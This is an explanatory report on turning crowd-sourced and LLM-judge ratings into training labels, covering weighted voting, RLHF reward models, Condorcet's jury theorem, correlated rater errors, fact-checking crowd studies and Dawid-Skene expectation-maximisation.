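# Training AI models on crowd-sourced truth labels, and how those labels can be manipulated

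## From many ratings to one training signal

Machine learning models learn from examples with known answers, but for many claims nobody has the answer. Checking one viral post about a vaccine can take an expert an afternoon, and social networks carry millions of posts. So developers sometimes ask many people to rate each claim, combine the ratings into a single verdict, and train a model on that verdict as though it were the right answer. The best-known public source of such ratings is X's Community Notes, where users write and rate notes that correct posts or add context to them.

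*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) traces the statistical idea behind crowd labelling to 1907, when Francis Galton observed that a crowd's combined guesses came close to the weight of an ox. ImageNet, the image collection behind much of modern computer vision, holds about 14 million annotations from roughly 25,000 online workers. Few of those workers had a reason to lie about what was in a photograph, but people labelling contested claims do have reasons to lie, and often they don't know the answer.

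In this report, a *rater* is any person, account or program whose rating counts. The *aggregation rule* is the procedure that turns individual ratings into one verdict, called the *crowd label*. *Ground truth* is the correct answer, established independently of the ratings. The training data does not indicate whether a crowd label matches ground truth.

### One claim, five raters

The claim that a person standing on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye is false, but many people believe it. Five raters mark it as follows.

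| Rater | Verdict | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | false | 0.9 |
| B | false | 0.8 |
| C | true | 0.5 |
| D | true | 0.4 |
| E | true | 0.3 |

A simple majority vote makes the crowd label "true", by three to two. Majority voting treats every rater as equally reliable, which is a strange thing to assume about strangers. A weighted vote drops that assumption. Each rater $m$ gets a *rater weight* $w_m$, a number of zero or more that sets how much the rating counts, and in the form that Ibrahim and colleagues give, the label is

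$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m \, \mathbb{I}[y_m = k]$$

$M$ is the number of raters, $y_m$ is the verdict of rater $m$, and $k$ runs over the possible verdicts. The term $\mathbb{I}[y_m = k]$ equals 1 if rater $m$ chose $k$ and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the weights of the raters who chose each verdict and picks the verdict with the largest total. If all the weights are equal, this is a majority vote.

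For the Great Wall claim, "false" gets 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 and "true" gets 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2. The two more trusted raters now outvote the three less trusted ones, so the crowd label becomes "false", which is correct.

But the ratings were the same in both calculations. If B's weight is cut from 0.8 to 0.2, "false" drops to 1.1 and loses. Whoever sets the weights therefore has a large influence on the label, and accurate weights are hard to get. The example assumes them, as if A and B had done well on earlier claims with known answers.

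### What the label trains

A model here is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called *parameters*. Training changes the parameters so that the model's outputs score better on some measure. Crowd labels can supply that measure in at least three ways.

The simplest method is *supervised learning*, with the label as the target for a *classifier*, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Each training example pairs an input (the Great Wall claim) with a target ("false"). The model produces an output, a *loss function* measures how far the output is from the target, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. After training on many thousands of pairs, the classifier can produce verdicts on claims that nobody has rated.

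Developers can also train on the individual ratings directly, without first computing a crowd label. Ibrahim and colleagues describe end-to-end methods that do this and estimate each rater's reliability along with the classifier. These methods often perform better but need more computation. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes multiplying each rater's share of the loss by a reliability score, based on whether the rater answers consistently over time and under different wordings. A person can be consistently wrong, so this score measures consistency more than accuracy.

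*Reinforcement learning* trains a model without target outputs. The model produces an output and receives a number, the *reward*, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is based on people's judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the method into four steps: people rank a language model's outputs, an aggregation rule combines their rankings, developers train a *reward model* on the combined rankings, and the reward model scores outputs while the language model trains. Developers use a reward model because training involves far more outputs than people could read.

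Most reward models learn from comparisons. In the widely used Bradley-Terry model, each text $x_i$ has a score $s_i$, and the probability that a rater prefers text 1 to text 2 is

$$\Pr(x_1 \succ x_2) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}}$$

If text 1 scores one point higher, raters should prefer it about 73% of the time. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing, and no particular score means "true". Lambert notes in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative shown, and that all the answers may be wrong. If two paragraphs both wrongly claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, raters will still pick the clearer one, and the reward model will learn from that choice.

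The remaining option is to use the crowd label itself as the reward. A model outputs a verdict on the Great Wall claim, the training program compares it with the stored label, and the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This takes few ratings when the model judges claims, because one stored label can grade any number of attempts. It is slow when the model writes, because people must rate every new text before it has a score. Reinforcement learning from community feedback, a proposal for training models to write Community Notes, faces this delay. A reward model avoids the delay but adds its own prediction errors to the crowd's.

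### What the raters meant

All of this arithmetic takes for granted that a rating means something definite. A thumbs-up beneath a claim could mean at least four things.

The rating could mean that the claim is *true*, or that it is *supported*, so that the evidence offered gives good reason to believe it. A claim can be one without the other more often than one might expect, since a true claim can cite an irrelevant source and good evidence sometimes supports a false one. The rating could also mean that the text is *helpful* to someone trying to understand or decide something, or the rater may just *like* it.

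A text can be true but unhelpful. Suppose a post alleges dangerous levels of lead in a city's tap water, and a note under it states that lead has the atomic number 82. The note doesn't help anyone decide whether to drink the water. A text can also be liked but false, such as the story that Einstein failed mathematics at school, which appeals to people who failed it themselves.

In *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset whose raters scored the correctness and helpfulness of answers separately, the two scores correlated strongly, at 0.85. On ordinary questions, wrong answers are usually useless, so either score could mostly substitute for the other. Still, correctness does not account for a little over a quarter of the variation in helpfulness. An average over ordinary questions is also weak evidence about persuasive falsehoods, where one would expect the two scores to differ most.

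Raters' written reasons also suggest that they consider correctness. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) searched raters' explanations for preferring one answer to another and found that 49.4% contained a word associated with correctness. The share was 62.4% for science and technology questions. These figures probably overstate how often raters cited correctness, because the keyword list included "complete", "missing" and "information", which people also use when an accurate answer is too short.

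The evidence is mixed on whether users prefer citations that support an answer's claims. On *Search Arena* (2025), a platform where users compare answers from models with web search, users favoured answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations raised an answer's appeal almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). A crowd label from those users would reward answers for looking well supported, even when they aren't. *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, found a clear preference for relevant and correctly attributed citations, so it would be too strong to say that people can't tell good citations from bad. The platforms differ in both their users and their questions, and it is hard to know which difference explains the results.

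Vague instructions add to the problem. Coyne cites OpenAI's 2022 guidance for InstructGPT, which asked raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and points out that a rater could reasonably take this as a question about company policy, community standards or their own opinion. The aggregation rule then combines answers to different questions, and no choice of weights can fix that afterwards. Coyne recommends asking about each quality separately, with raters and rules suited to each.

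### Evidence or authority

Even when the question is clear, developers must decide how to use the answers. They can treat ratings as *evidence* about something, in which case the raters can be mistaken. They can also give ratings *authority*, in which case the vote settles the matter because of who voted. Coyne adds a third role, *extension*, in which raters imitate the judgment of the system's designers, who may overrule them at will.

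Only the evidence reading makes sense for the Great Wall claim, because a vote can't make the Wall visible. Coyne puts factual accuracy in this category, giving the example of whether a medication dose is correct. Offensiveness is different because the aim is to find out the community's own standards, and raters provide evidence of those standards roughly as poll respondents do. The authority reading becomes plausible where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard could decide between them. Style more or less fits the extension reading, since whether a chatbot should sound excited is largely up to its maker.

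Coyne's most interesting case is whether a language model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but Coyne treats what the model should do with that fact as a question of authority, on grounds of democratic legitimacy. One objection is that a representative panel might vote to withhold a plain fact from people who asked for it. The distinction is still useful, because a crowd may have the standing to decide whether a platform should display a note without having the knowledge to judge whether the note is accurate.

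The choice affects how to judge the weighted vote. On the evidence reading, it is good that A and B outvoted the other three, provided their weights reflect accuracy, but on the authority reading it looks like disenfranchisement. If raters count because they represent the public, a developer should choose them at random or for representativeness, and should not remove people for disagreeing. High agreement among raters is reassuring when they are judging a fact, but it is not what a developer should check for when they are representing the public.

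Some combinations are coherent. Coyne borrows a comparison with a jury from the philosopher David Estlund: people have reason to comply with a jury's verdict both because it tends to be correct and because of how the court selected the jurors. Coyne warns against a company presenting its labels as the public's decision while keeping control of the instructions and the choice of raters. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. The people a system affects are typically not its raters, but they may have views on which labels it should use and how much to trust each source. On that account, the $w_m$ in the formula should also be decided collectively.

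Yang (2026), in *Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning*, goes further and proposes that developers assume there is no universally accessible true answer and build supervision from many contributors' partial views. The idea began with ambiguous medical images, where it has some merit as a working assumption. But Yang would allow the assumption even where a true answer exists, which seems a mistake for factual claims, because nobody can say that the crowd got a claim wrong without an answer independent of the contributors.

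### Keeping the disagreement

The crowd label for the Great Wall claim is "false", full stop. The 1.7 to 1.2 split behind it is gone. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, complain that common training methods treat a 3–2 vote exactly like a 5–0 vote. Their remedy keeps the single label and turns down its influence on training. They compute the weighted share $P_k$ behind each option and from it a consistency score

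$$s = 1 - H, \qquad H = -\sum_k P_k \log_2 P_k$$

where $H$, the entropy, is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. The shares in the five-rater example are about 0.59 and 0.41, so $s$ comes to roughly 0.02, against 1 for unanimity. That sounds drastic, but a further step rescales the score to a range that starts at one half. A hopelessly split vote therefore still counts at least half as much as a unanimous one.

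A *soft label* instead uses the split in ratings as the training target (59% "false", 41% "true"). *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) compared the two approaches on enthymemes, arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. A model trained on majority labels found 60.8% of the implicit cases, and one trained on soft labels found 70.6%. Raters disagree most on these cases, and majority voting tends to label them "none". The result is preliminary, and the two models also differed in their training objective, so the soft labels may not account for all of the improvement.

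The broader case for keeping disagreement is that much of it isn't error. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) recounts Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's finding that disagreement over whether one sentence follows from another persists as more ratings come in, whereas random errors should average out. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, add that a majority label can represent almost nobody. In one study of emotion recognition, raters agreed with the majority less than half the time on average. In another study, 13 experts diagnosed 427 radiological images, and none matched the majority on more than 89% of them. The radiology study is weaker evidence than the emotion study, since a scan usually has a right answer and the dissenter may have missed it.

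Developers often select for agreement instead. *HelpSteer2* (2024) collected up to five ratings per answer, kept the three that agreed most, and then dropped about a tenth of the samples because their raters still differed too much. This filtering makes the dataset more consistent but removes the evidence of which questions were hard.

Some disagreement should be removed. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't, and cites a finding that raters give inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. Keeping all disagreement also costs money, since each item needs several raters, and it complicates evaluation when there is no single answer to score against.

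For matters of taste or community standards, the split is arguably the right answer, and reducing it to a single answer loses information. But a factual claim like the one about the Great Wall is either true or false. The 0.59 describes five people's ratings and the weights assigned to them. Whether it can also serve as a probability that the claim is false depends on how those people came to agree.

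## When agreement is evidence of truth

The weighted ratings of the Great Wall claim came to 59% for "false". We can turn that figure into a probability that the claim is false only if we know how often each rater is right and whether raters tend to be wrong about the same claims. The French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out the simplest case in 1785, and his result is called *Condorcet's jury theorem*.

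Condorcet's jury theorem is about a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that each rater picks the correct option with the same probability $p$, which is greater than one half. It also assumes that the raters' errors are independent, meaning that, given which option is correct, learning that one rater was wrong doesn't change the chance that another was. Then a larger group is more likely to reach the correct verdict (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and that probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

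Take three raters who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. So the majority is right 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than any one of them. For any odd number $n$ of raters the probability is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

which adds up the chances of every outcome in which more than half the raters are right.

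| Each rater is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 75% | 98% |
| 51% of the time | 53% | 58% |
| 40% of the time | 25% | 2% |

If 101 raters each have a 60% chance of being right, about 61 should vote correctly, and the number will rarely fall to 50 or below, where the majority would be wrong. If each has a 40% chance, the majority will usually be wrong, and adding raters makes a wrong verdict nearly certain. This can happen with popular misconceptions, which most people believe. The votes alone don't distinguish the two cases, because about 61 of the 101 raters agree with each other in both.

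### Weights from known accuracies

Condorcet gave every rater the same accuracy. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 what to do when accuracies differ and are known. If errors are independent and both options are equally likely beforehand, the weighted vote with the best chance of being correct gives rater $m$, who is right with probability $p_m$, the weight

$$w_m = \ln \frac{p_m}{1-p_m}$$

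A rater who is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to vote "false" when the claim is false as when it is true. If raters judge independently, we can multiply these ratios across raters. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is what a weighted vote computes.

If three raters have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, their weights are about 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weaker raters have a combined weight of 0.81, which is too little to overrule the strong one, so the best rule for this panel is to ignore them. That rule is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple majority. But six raters with an accuracy of 0.6 would overrule the strong one if they all agreed, because their combined weight would be 2.43.

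A weighted share of the vote is a poor substitute for a probability, even when the weights are good. Suppose the weights in the Great Wall example (0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3) were the raters' accuracies. Rater C would be guessing at random and would get a weight of zero. D and E would be doing worse than chance and would get negative weights, so their votes for "true" would count as evidence for "false". The odds in favour of "false" would be 9 × 4 × 1 × 1.5 × 2.33, or about 126 to 1, which is a probability above 99%. The same five ratings gave "false" a weighted share of 59%.

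However, the 126 to 1 odds are sensitive to errors in the raters' estimated accuracy and to copying between raters. Raising a rater's estimated accuracy from 0.9 to 0.99 roughly doubles the weight of their vote, from 2.2 to 4.6, and a rater could get the higher estimate by being lucky on a few early claims. Accuracy is even harder to estimate without any known answers. If B had copied A, B's vote would add no evidence, and the factor of 4 would have to be removed.

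### How many raters a crowd is worth

Raters can make the same mistake without copying each other. They may have read the same false story or share a political loyalty. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that raters make together more often than they would if they judged independently. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how much these errors weaken agreement as evidence.

If every rater's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two raters have correlation $r$, the average of $n$ errors has variance $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}(1+(n-1)r)$. With independent errors it would be $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$. The correlated crowd's average is thus as noisy as the average of a smaller independent crowd, whose size is the *effective number of raters*:

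$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With a correlation of only 0.1, 101 raters are worth 101/11, or about 9, independent raters. A thousand are worth 9.9, and no number of raters can be worth more than 10, because the formula's upper limit is $1/r$.

Putting the effective number back into Condorcet's theorem can give a badly wrong estimate of the majority's accuracy. Suppose 101 raters are each right 60% of the time. On one claim in ten they all repeat a single person's answer, and otherwise they judge independently. The correlation is 0.1, and the majority is right about 94% of the time. Suppose instead that claims vary in how misleading they are, so that the share of people who would judge a claim correctly is spread around 60% (following a beta distribution). With a spread that again gives a correlation of 0.1, the majority is right only about 73% of the time, roughly the same as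 nine independent raters. Adding raters barely helps in that case, because the majority's accuracy levels off near 74%, and most people get the remaining quarter or so of claims wrong.

This example also illustrates a philosophical objection to the theorem. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2019), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that its premises of independence and competence are in fundamental tension. A misleading headline gives many readers the same false impression, so their errors are correlated. Considering each headline separately could restore independence, since the remaining errors may be unrelated. But then the competence premise has to hold for each headline, and it fails for the misleading ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the infallibility of huge groups results from unjustified premises, while the modest claim that larger groups are more reliable survives. That seems right, but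 the modest claim is much less useful to someone who wants to treat a large majority's answer as correct.

### Panels of language models

A rater can be a program, and developers now often use language models to judge the outputs of other models. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that these models' judgments are far from independent, even when the models come from different companies.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already judged each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent raters. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model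 was right on 71.8%. Kohli also simulated a panel with the same individual error patterns but independent errors, accounting for differences in difficulty between pairs. That panel was right about 94% of the time.

All nine models agreed on 319 of the pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time. A developer might naturally keep only the unanimous verdicts as training labels, and would then have hundreds of times as many wrong labels as independent errors would produce.

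"Wrong" here means disagreeing with most of a hundred people about sentences that can be ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But Kohli got a similar effective number, 2.0, on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers with fixed correct choices. Simulated panels of ten humans had much higher effective numbers on the sentence tasks, between 4.0 and 5.8. That comparison probably overstates the humans' advantage, because Kohli drew their votes from the pooled answers of the same hundred people whose majority defined correctness, and votes drawn this way can't show whether particular people tend to err together.

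Weighting each model by its measured accuracy raised the panel's accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%. One reason is that the models were about equally accurate on this task, between 64% and 72%, so any sensible weights would be nearly equal. The larger reason is that weighting changes how much each model's errors count but doesn't make those errors less correlated. Asking the models to reason step by step made the problem slightly worse, raising the correlation to 0.46.

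Kohli's panel included older models such as GPT-4o. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models and found more correlation. On 400 RewardBench pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth 1.4 independent raters. The team also built ten judges from five small open models, using two prompts per model. These judges had a correlation of about 0.2 and were together worth between 3.5 and 4 independent raters.

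The majority vote of the three frontier models was still right on 93% of the pairs, against 60% for the ten small judges (counting ties as errors). Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number measures lost information and does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. As their results show, a panel of accurate raters who make errors together can easily beat a diverse panel of poor ones. But the correlation between raters makes their agreement weaker evidence of truth. In up to 28% of the comparisons between sets of answers, one set was significantly better under a statistical test that treated every vote as a separate observation, but not under a test that counted each pair once.

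Choosing models from different companies helps less than one would hope. In Kohli's data, the correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among frontier models. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels product attributes for online shops, reports a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat every individual judge, so a panel can be useful even when its judges are correlated.

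Whether models make the same mistakes seems to depend more on their capability than on which company made them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covered 349 models in its largest dataset, found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. In another dataset, two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes grew more similar as their capabilities increased. Nobody has established why. Part of the pattern could come from errors in the benchmarks' reference answers. A model that is right 92% of the time makes few errors, so even a handful of wrong reference answers would look like mistakes that all the best models share. Hossain and colleagues tested their main panel by deliberately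 corrupting up to 10% of the reference answers, and the correlation barely changed. But that panel of small models was wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so the test is less reassuring about frontier models.

Some of the evidence is also weaker than it looks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, and attributes the gap to correlated errors. But a majority can be less accurate than its best member even when errors are uncorrelated, as with the three raters above. The paper also says the panel collectively "knows" the answer because at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. With four options per question, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time. Better evidence of correlated errors is that models that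 missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of *trusted labels*, checked against ground truth, to measure shared errors before choosing a voting rule. When they tried this on eight datasets of factual claims, with 100 human-labelled examples from each, plain majority voting was the best choice every time. So trusted labels may be more useful for judging how much to believe a majority than for choosing a rule to replace it.

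### Can ordinary people judge the news?

Condorcet's theorem also requires raters to be right more often than not. Two 2021 studies tested whether ordinary Americans meet that condition when judging news articles, and seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for possible fact-checking. The researchers recruited 1,128 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and showed each the headline and opening sentence of 20 articles. Half the participants also saw the publisher's name. Participants rated each article on seven scales, such as accuracy and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged these into one score. Three professional fact-checkers read and researched every article.

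The fact-checkers' scores correlated with each other at only 0.62, and all three chose the same category (true, misleading, false or not sure) for just under half the articles. Allen and colleagues then simulated crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. When participants were shown the publisher, the ratings of a crowd of eight correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, which was not significantly below 0.62, and those of a crowd of 22 reached 0.66. If most of the fact-checkers had rated one article true but not another, a crowd of 26 rated the first higher 86% of the time. Each rating took about 36 seconds, and ten ratings cost roughly 90 cents. Individual participants were often wrong, as one would expect if the crowd's accuracy came from averaging.

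Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) made the task harder in *Moderating with the Mob*. Every day they took the most popular new article from each of three groups of low-quality news sources (left-leaning, right-leaning and without a clear slant) and sent each article to about 90 Americans and a panel of professional fact-checkers. Everyone read the full article and rated it within 72 hours of publication. This produced 12,883 ratings of 135 articles. An article counted as false if "false" was the fact-checkers' most common answer.

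*A Modest Ox* (2021), an article by the same team for Tech Policy Press, reports that simple voting rules with ordinary or politically balanced crowds matched the fact-checkers' verdict less than 63% of the time. A single fact-checker matched the others 72.8% of the time. The team also trained machine learning models on the crowd's responses, but most did no better than the simple rules. Two reached 68%, one using 25 ordinary people and the other using ten people with high political knowledge. That was close to the 69.4% benchmark for the articles in that test, but picking the best two of many methods tends to overstate their accuracy.

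If 25 independent raters were each right 60% of the time, their majority would be right about 85% of the time. A majority accuracy near 62% would suggest either independent raters who are each right only 53% of the time, or better raters who make many of the same errors. The published accuracies fit both explanations.

The studies disagree partly because of how they scored the crowd and the fact-checkers. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) point out that Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but compared each fact-checker with only one other. An average is less noisy and therefore easier to match. When Allen and colleagues scored both against a single fact-checker, in an appendix, the crowd did slightly worse. Godel and colleagues' comparison was also uneven,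 though it isn't clear which side it favoured. With 135 articles, sampling error is also about 8 percentage points either way, so the gap between a crowd at 62% and a fact-checker at 69% might be due to chance.

The studies also used different articles. Godel and colleagues used only low-quality sources, and they report unpublished evidence that people judge mainstream news better. But when Resnick and colleagues had new raters judge 368 articles drawn from both studies, the crowds did well on both collections. On the low-quality articles from the Godel study, a group of 19 or more lay raters predicted another journalist's judgment better than a panel of three journalists did. The choice of articles therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

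Timing is a more likely explanation. Resnick and colleagues, like Allen and colleagues, collected ratings weeks or months after publication, when corrections had had time to circulate. A crowd might seem accurate partly because it has already learned from professional fact-checkers, which it can't do on the day a story appears. This matters less for training data, which can usually wait a few months, than for a platform that wants to label posts before they spread. But a model trained on those late labels may still have to judge claims on their first day.

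Crowds also did better when raters searched for evidence before answering. Resnick and colleagues assigned people to three conditions. One group read the article and rated how misleading it was, a second also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found, and a third reviewed links that the second group had submitted. In the reading-only condition, it took about eight raters to match one journalist, and even 54 could not match two. In the search condition, about 15 raters matched three journalists. More people dropped out or failed the qualifying quiz in the search condition, so the raters who remained may have been more diligent to begin with.

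Martel, Allen and colleagues (2023) reviewed the research in *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* and reached an optimistic conclusion. Three of the review's four authors had also written the 2021 study with the Facebook articles, so it is not an independent verdict on the dispute. All of these studies are also limited by their ground truth, which is itself the agreement of a few professionals. Four liberal raters who searched for evidence could match two of Resnick's journalists, while 18 conservative raters could not. The conservatives may have been less accurate, or the journalists may have leaned left, and the data can't show which explanation is right.

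Raters who reviewed links found by other people agreed with one another more than raters who searched for themselves, and the liberals and conservatives among them were closer together. Individually, reviewers and searchers predicted a journalist's rating about equally well, but the reviewers did worse when their ratings were averaged. Fifteen independent searchers matched the performance of three journalists, while even 54 reviewers did not. Resnick and colleagues suggest that looking at the same links gave the reviewers correlated errors, which averaging cannot remove. Raters who all asked the same chatbot before rating would have the same problem.

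## Learning whom to trust from agreement alone

A weighted vote needs an estimate of each rater's accuracy. A developer can test raters on claims with known answers, but often nobody has such answers. The developer can then estimate accuracy from how often raters agree with one another, because accurate raters who judge independently tend to agree, while poor raters agree with everyone less often. The standard method for turning agreement into weights dates from 1979. It works well on many datasets but can fail badly when raters copy each other.

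### The Dawid–Skene model

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene assumed that each claim has a true label that nobody observes. Each rater has an *error table*, which gives the probability of each verdict for each possible true label. Here is an example with two verdicts.

| | Rater says "false" | Rater says "true" |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is false | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The claim is true | 0.3 | 0.7 |

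The model also assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true label, as Condorcet did. If we knew every rater's table, Bayes' rule would give the probability that the true label is $k$:

$$\Pr(k \mid y_1, \dots, y_M) \propto d_k \prod_{m=1}^{M} \pi_m(y_m \mid k)$$

Here $d_k$ is the share of all claims whose true label is $k$, and $\pi_m(y_m \mid k)$ is the entry in rater $m$'s table for the verdict they gave when the true label is $k$. When the rater above says "false", the odds that the claim is false go up by a factor of 0.9/0.3 = 3, and when they say "true", the odds that it is true go up by a factor of 0.7/0.1 = 7. This rater's "true" is therefore stronger evidence than their "false", and a single weight per rater can't express that difference.

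A single accuracy figure can also mislead. If 90% of claims are false, a rater who calls every claim false is right 90% of the time. But both rows of that rater's table are the same, so the factor is 1 and the verdicts have no effect.

Estimating error tables for $M$ raters and $K$ possible verdicts requires at least on the order of $MK^2$ ratings, according to Ibrahim and colleagues. The simpler *one-coin model* gives each rater one accuracy $p_m$ that applies to every claim.

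### Two rounds of expectation-maximisation

If we knew the true labels, we could measure each rater's accuracy, and if we knew the accuracies, we could compute the labels. *Expectation-maximisation* (EM) starts with a guess at one, uses it to estimate the other, and repeats.

Suppose the five raters from the Great Wall example also rated five other claims. T stands for "true" and F for "false".

| Claim | A | B | C | D | E | Majority | After round 1 | After round 2 |
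|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | F | T | F | T | F | F, 93% | F, 99% |
| 2 | T | T | T | F | T | T | T, 98% | T, over 99% |
| 3 | T | T | F | F | T | T | T, 93% | T, 99% |
| 4 | F | F | F | F | T | F | F, 98% | F, over 99% |
| 5 | T | T | T | T | T | T | T, over 99% | T, over 99% |
| Great Wall | F | F | T | T | T | T | F, 76% | F, 99% |

We use the one-coin model, treat both labels as equally likely beforehand, and start with the majority's verdicts.

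1. *Estimate the accuracies.* A and B each agree with the majority on five claims out of six, so their estimated accuracy is 83%. C, D and E agree on four out of six, which gives 67%.
2. *Recompute the labels.* A's or B's verdict now multiplies the odds by 0.83/0.17 = 5, and a verdict from C, D or E multiplies them by 2. On the Great Wall claim, "false" gets 5 × 5 = 25 and "true" gets 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The odds are 25 to 8 in favour of "false", a probability of 76%.

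The second round repeats both steps but counts agreement in fractions. A gets 0.76 of a point for the Great Wall claim and C gets 0.24. The estimated accuracies become 93% for A and B, 56% for C, and 54% for D and E. These accuracies raise the probability that the Great Wall claim is false to 99%.

EM has recovered the right answer without any known answers, even though the crowd voted for the wrong one. Its second step is the Nitzan–Paroush weighted vote, with estimated accuracies in place of known ones. Six claims are too few to justify 99% confidence, but the calculation treats the estimated accuracies as exact. Further rounds push the estimates for A and B towards 100% and the other three towards 50%, and an estimate that reaches 100% can never come down again.

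A bigger worry about this table is that EM rates A and B as reliable because they always agree, which they would also do if B had copied A.

### What the guarantees require

For decades EM was popular with little theory to explain when it should work. Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, proved that a version of it makes exponentially few errors as the crowd grows. Their version prevents estimated accuracies from reaching 0 or 1, and it uses a special starting point in place of the majority vote. In its simplest form, their bound on the share of wrong labels is

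$$\text{error rate} \le e^{-n\bar\nu/2}, \qquad \bar\nu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2p_i - 1)^2$$

for $n$ raters with accuracies $p_i$. A rater who guesses adds nothing to $\bar\nu$, and a perfect rater adds $1/n$. (A second term improves the bound when nearly everyone is very accurate.) Gao and Zhou also proved that no method can do better in general, apart from a constant factor in the exponent.

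If 20 of 200 raters are always right and the other 180 guess, then $\bar\nu$ is 0.1 and the formula gives an error rate of $e^{-10}$, less than one label in 20,000. A simple majority vote of the same crowd would be wrong about 7% of the time, because the guessers sometimes outvote the experts by chance.

The theorem requires every rater to rate every claim. Raters' errors must be independent, and each rater's accuracy must stay the same across claims. The crowd must have enough total skill, and true and false claims must not be evenly balanced, because the starting procedure fails if they are. The number of claims must also exceed the square of the number of raters by a logarithmic factor. With 200 raters, each would have to rate over half a million claims. EM often does well when these conditions aren't met, but the theorem doesn't explain its success in those cases.

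The assumption of constant accuracy is easy to violate. Gao and Zhou describe an example, due to Nihar Shah, with two types of claim. Half the raters are right 80% of the time on the first type and guess on the second, and the other half do the reverse. If the second type is rare, the second group guesses on nearly every claim, so EM gives them almost no weight. The labels for the rare claims then depend on the first group, who are guessing. Majority voting does much better here because it gives every rater equal weight. In the same way, EM could discount the few medical experts in a crowd that mostly judges political claims.

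### The reversed crowd

Even when the model is exactly right, two opposite explanations fit the ratings equally well. Either A and B are right 93% of the time and the Great Wall claim is false, or they are right 7% of the time, every label is reversed, and the claim is true. Replacing each accuracy $p$ with $1-p$ and reversing every label leaves the probability of the ratings unchanged, so no amount of data can distinguish between the two explanations.

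Gao and Zhou break the tie by assuming that raters are better than chance on average. After running EM, they reverse every label if the raters' average estimated accuracy is one half or less. Some raters can still be worse than chance, and their verdicts can count as evidence for the opposite label, as long as most of the others are accurate enough to reveal that these raters are usually wrong.

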